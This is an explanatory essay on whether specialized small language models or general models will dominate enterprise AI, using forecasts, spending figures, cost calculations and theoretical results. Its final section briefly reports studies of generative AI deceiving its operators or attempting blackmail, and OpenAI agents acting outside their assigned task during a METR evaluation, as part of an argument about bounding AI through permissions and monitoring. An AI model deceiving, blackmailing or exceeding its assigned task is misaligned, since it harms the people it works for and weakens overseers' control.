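| Forecast | Deadline | Data that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, April 2025: three times as much use of small, task-specific models as of general ones | 2027 | Companies' request logs, including models on their own machines |
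| Gartner, July 2025: over half of the models enterprises use will be domain-specific | 2027 | A survey of the models each company runs |
| Gartner, July 2025: foundation models will remain the largest area of model spending | "Coming years" | Spending by type of model |
| *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*: small models will handle most requests within agents | None | Agents' request logs, with success rates |
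| Marcus, October 2025: developers should build narrow tools | None | None, since it is a recommendation |
| Goldfeder and colleagues, February 2026: a protein specialist will beat a system that also folds laundry | None | Blind tests such as CASP, with a rule about internal routing |

All of the forecasts in the table are still open. The one about spending is on course.

### What companies buy and use

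Specialized models are growing quickly from a small base, according to Gartner's own figures. The 2024 figures come from its July 2025 announcement, and the later ones from Gartner (2026). The 2026 figures are full-year projections.

| Year | Foundation models | Specialized models | Specialized share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5.4 billion | $0.3 billion | 5% |
| 2025 | $11.4 billion | $1.6 billion | 12% |
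| 2026 | $23.4 billion | $4.9 billion | 17% |

If both categories kept growing at their 2026 rates, specialized models would overtake foundation models in 2030. But growth rates that high rarely last, and specialized models started from almost nothing.

Spending figures can't show whether the usage forecast is right, because small models are cheap. With $4.9 billion spent on specialized models and $23.4 billion on general ones, specialized models would have three times the usage if each unit of use cost about a fourteenth as much. That is within the range the Nvidia researchers gave. A company that downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers also adds nothing to the total for specialized models.

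Evidence from the largest published study of usage favors general models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 300 models. Models that only their developers can run, such as Claude, accounted for about 70% of tokens over the year to November 2025. Models with downloadable weights reached about a third of tokens by the end of that period. The most popular of these, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, were also general-purpose.

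*The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post by the software company Mozilla.ai, notes that the study found a falling share of use for models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, while use of those with 15 to 70 billion surged. Mozilla.ai objects that many people run small models on their own laptops and servers, where OpenRouter can't count that use. This is a serious gap in the data, though Mozilla.ai also uses the post to promote a tool for tracking such use.

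The investment firm ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI* provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that companies building AI products use 3.1 model providers on average, up from 2.8 six months earlier. The firm also reports that many companies in its network send most of their work to smaller or fine-tuned models and only the hardest tasks to the leading ones. This is close to what Gartner predicted, but it is based on what members of the network told ICONIQ, not on counts of requests.

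Individuals have adopted general assistants. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. No specialized AI product that people choose to open and talk to has a comparable number of users. This doesn't contradict Gartner's forecast, which concerned organizations.

### When a cheaper model pays

A low price per request can mislead if the cheaper model fails more often. On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a model with downloadable weights. Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

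Let C be the cost of one attempt by Opus and L the loss from a failed task, such as the time an engineer spends repairing the code. The average cost per task is C + 0.15L with Opus and 0.1C + 0.35L with Ergo. Ergo is therefore the cheaper choice when

L < 4.5C.

If an Opus attempt costs $1, Ergo saves money as long as a failure costs less than $4.50, which is three minutes of work for an engineer who earns $90 an hour.

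A company can often do better by trying Ergo first and passing its failures to Opus. Suppose an automatic test catches every failure at no cost, and Opus can do everything Ergo can. Ergo then attempts every task and Opus attempts the 35% that Ergo fails, so the average cost is 0.45C + 0.15L.

| Cost of a failure | Ergo alone | Opus alone | Ergo first, then Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.45 | $1.15 | $0.60 |
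| $4.50 | $1.68 | $1.68 | $1.13 |
| $20 | $7.10 | $4.00 | $3.45 |

With a free and reliable test, starting with Opus never makes sense. But if testing Ergo's answer costs more than 55 cents, skipping Ergo is cheaper. Programmers usually have automatic tests, but a law firm may need a lawyer to read the whole answer, and an unnoticed mistake can cost far more than $20.

Under this arrangement, Ergo would receive 100 requests for every 35 that reached Opus, or about 2.9 times as many, so Gartner's ratio is plausible for companies that can check work cheaply. But Amazon presented Ergo as an alternative to Chinese open models, which are mostly general-purpose, so its success would be evidence in favor of cheap models, but not necessarily specialized ones.

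### What the no-free-lunch theorem leaves out

Goldfeder and colleagues rely heavily on the no-free-lunch theorem, whose best-known version David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It states that no single method works best on every possible problem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a simple form for learning from examples. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and a learner has seen the right answers for m of the inputs. Exactly

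k<sup>n−m</sup>

rules fit everything the learner has seen. For any input it hasn't seen, each of the k answers is correct under exactly k<sup>n−m−1</sup> of those rules, so the examples favor none of them.

For example, a mail filter might record whether the sender is known, whether the message contains a link and whether it mentions money. That gives eight kinds of message. If the training data gives the correct labels for six kinds, four rules for labeling all eight fit that data. For each of the other two kinds, two of the rules label the message as spam and two don't. Averaged over the four rules, every learning method gets half of the unseen kinds right.

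The theorem is correct, but its average gives every rule the same weight. Most of the 256 possible rules for the mail filter are arbitrary patterns that nobody's mail follows. Real spam tends to follow simple rules, such as "unknown sender with a link", so a learner that favors them can do much better than chance.

Under the theorem, specialized systems also have no advantage over general ones. Averaged over all possible rules for labeling messages as spam, a program built only to detect spam does no better on unseen messages than a general model or random guessing. Specialized systems succeed because their makers use knowledge of the real problem, but a general model can learn the same knowledge from data.

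Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, raised a related objection in December 2025, writing that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people, with their limited time and memory, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but the tasks people will pay for are also a tiny fraction of those problems, and a system that covered those tasks would be general enough to displace most specialists.

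A better argument in the same paper concerns limited resources. A system that divides a fixed amount of energy among endless tasks has almost none left for each. How much this matters in practice depends on how much of the training the tasks can share. Suppose that a developer has a training budget E for T tasks, and that a share s of the training helps all of them equally. Each task then benefits from

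sE + (1 − s)E/T.

If a training budget is split evenly among 100 tasks and no training is shared, each task gets 1% of the budget. If 90% of the training is useful for every task, each task benefits from 90.1% of the budget. A developer who spent the whole budget on one task would still have a small advantage on that task, but one who split it among 100 separate specialists would give each only 1%. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that training on one task also sometimes makes a model worse at another. Predicting protein structures and folding laundry probably share little, while translation and legal search share a great deal.

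### When a generalist matches every specialist

A theorem in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) points to the opposite conclusion. It concerns the distinctions between situations that a model must make to predict text well.

Suppose a bank uses AI for two jobs when a customer's card is stolen, lost or damaged. A model that decides whether to start a fraud investigation only has to tell stolen cards from the others. A model that writes the replacement letter only has to recognize damaged cards, which the customer must send back. Each specialist can treat two of the three situations as the same. A generalist has to tell all three apart, but then it has everything it needs for both jobs.

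The theorem concerns a model's excess loss, which is the part of its prediction error that it could avoid by making the right distinctions. If a generalist has no excess loss on an equal mixture of tasks, it has none on any single task, because excess loss can't be negative and an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if they are all zero. The generalist therefore matches every specialist on that specialist's own task.

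A specialist that ignores a distinction does worse on any task that needs it. The fraud model can't distinguish lost cards from damaged ones when it writes a letter. If the three situations are equally common, it can do no better than give each of those two versions a probability of 50%. The avoidable penalty is ln 2, or 0.69, in two-thirds of cases, which averages 0.46 over all cases.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The number of possible situations must be finite, the model's weights must stay fixed, and the model must make the best possible use of every distinction it has learned. The model also needs enough capacity, because one that could represent only two situations would be adequate for either job at the bank but could not do both perfectly. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training reaches zero excess loss. Dalla Riva tested the wider theory only on very small models,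 using texts such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in several languages.

Under the theorem, even a perfect generalist only matches the specialists, and the theorem doesn't account for what each model costs to run. The Nvidia researchers could accept it and still recommend small models. But the theorem does undermine the claim that breadth must reduce quality, because breadth reduces quality only when a model has too little capacity or training. Developers have been increasing both for years, which may be why general models keep catching up with specialists in language work.

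### The argument for bounded services

The forecasts about small models are often part of a broader argument that AI will remain a collection of services with limited jobs. It has four premises:

- Specialized systems are cheaper to run than general ones.
- Buyers want particular tasks done and don't need one system that can do everything.
- Organizations divide labor among people, and will divide it among AI systems too.
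- People can test a system more thoroughly if its job is limited.

The premise about cost is true for frequent, simple tasks whose results are easy to check, but it is often false for other tasks, as the Ergo example shows.

The premise about buyers has good support. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in AI companies, estimated that businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, including $19 billion on finished applications. A firm that buys contract-review software wants its contracts reviewed and may not care which model the software uses. That model is often a general-purpose one, as it is at the legal AI company Harvey.

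Experiments with groups of AI agents give some support to the premise about division of labor. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents bid for the right to carry out the next step of a financial research task. The researchers added a generalist that could use all four tools, including web search and a database of company filings, and expected that it might take over. The specialists still won many of the auctions, though this doesn't show that they gave better answers. The researchers attribute the specialists' wins to the generalist's instructions, which had to cover everything from formatting requests to checking sums, while each specialist's instructions dealt with one part of the problem.

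Gao and Meluso (2026), in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, found that the best mix of specialists and generalists depends on the task. Groups of generalists, artificial agents that could each interpret many kinds of action, did better at generating ideas, choosing among options and coordinating, while groups of specialists with a few generalists as mediators did better at negotiating.

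The premise that narrow services are easier to test is mostly right. If a service passes 3,000 tests drawn from its normal work without a failure, its makers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases. To say the same about each of 1,000 different tasks, the makers of a general assistant would need three million tests. But this confidence is justified only while the work stays the same, as Waymo's trouble with temporary road closures illustrates.

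### Different models or different roles

Of the four premises, only the one about cost favors specialized models. The other three could be true even if every service ran on the same general model, with different instructions and tools for each job.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense that scientists use to edit genes. The search resembled a bounded service because the agents had a defined job and limited time. But they were copies of a general model, so only their role was specialized. People may also have supplied some of the focus. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who said a Copenhagen team had already made essentially the same finding, thought people had probably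 guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Roles are easy to create because a developer only has to write instructions and choose tools, but they don't add any ability to the model. Dalla Riva also shows that if a model with fixed weights can't distinguish two situations under any prompt, no role will help it do so. A hospital can tell a general model to act as an expert on readmissions, but the instruction won't teach it the patterns in that hospital's records.

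A role can also be a step toward a specialized model. MetaGPT gives its agents roles such as product manager, architect and engineer. When the Nvidia researchers estimated that small models could handle 60% of MetaGPT's requests, they were proposing to fill some of those roles with separately trained models. This would save money only where a role is used enough to recover the cost of its small model before the company's needs change or a new general model makes the small one obsolete.

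### Does a narrow role keep a general model bounded?

A chess engine can't send e-mail. A general model that a developer has told to discuss only chess may still be able to write an e-mail, and to send it if it has access to a mail program, because instructions don't remove a model's abilities.

In *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, Marcus (2025) cited studies in which generative AI had deceived its operators or tried to use blackmail. He wrote that AlphaFold and Waymo's driving systems wouldn't misbehave in that way because their "operating parameters are much narrower". In July 2026, OpenAI agents acted outside their assigned task during an evaluation, according to an investigation the evaluation group METR published in August.

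Defenders of bounded services could reply that Drexler never relied on instructions alone, so the failure of instructions is a reason to enforce his limits on time and resources from outside. They could also point out, correctly, that the great majority of requests to general models end without incident, but rare failures matter at this scale. If general models carry out a billion tasks a day and one in a million goes beyond its assignment, 1,000 tasks a day will do so.

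The reply about outside limits is the stronger one, and developers can already apply it. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* distinguishes agents in which the language model decides which tools to use from those in which ordinary code does. In the second kind, an insurer's program could send each letter to a general model and accept only one of five labels in return, such as "new claim" or "complaint". The model could still choose the wrong label, but it couldn't pay a claim or contact anyone, because the program ignores anything except the five labels.

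Such a service stays bounded however capable the model is, but it loses much of a general model's value because a programmer has to decide every step in advance. Companies buy agents largely to avoid that work. A research agent that is allowed to run code and follow unexpected leads can do far more than a program that sorts letters, but the agent's limits depend on its permissions, monitoring and whether the model follows its instructions.
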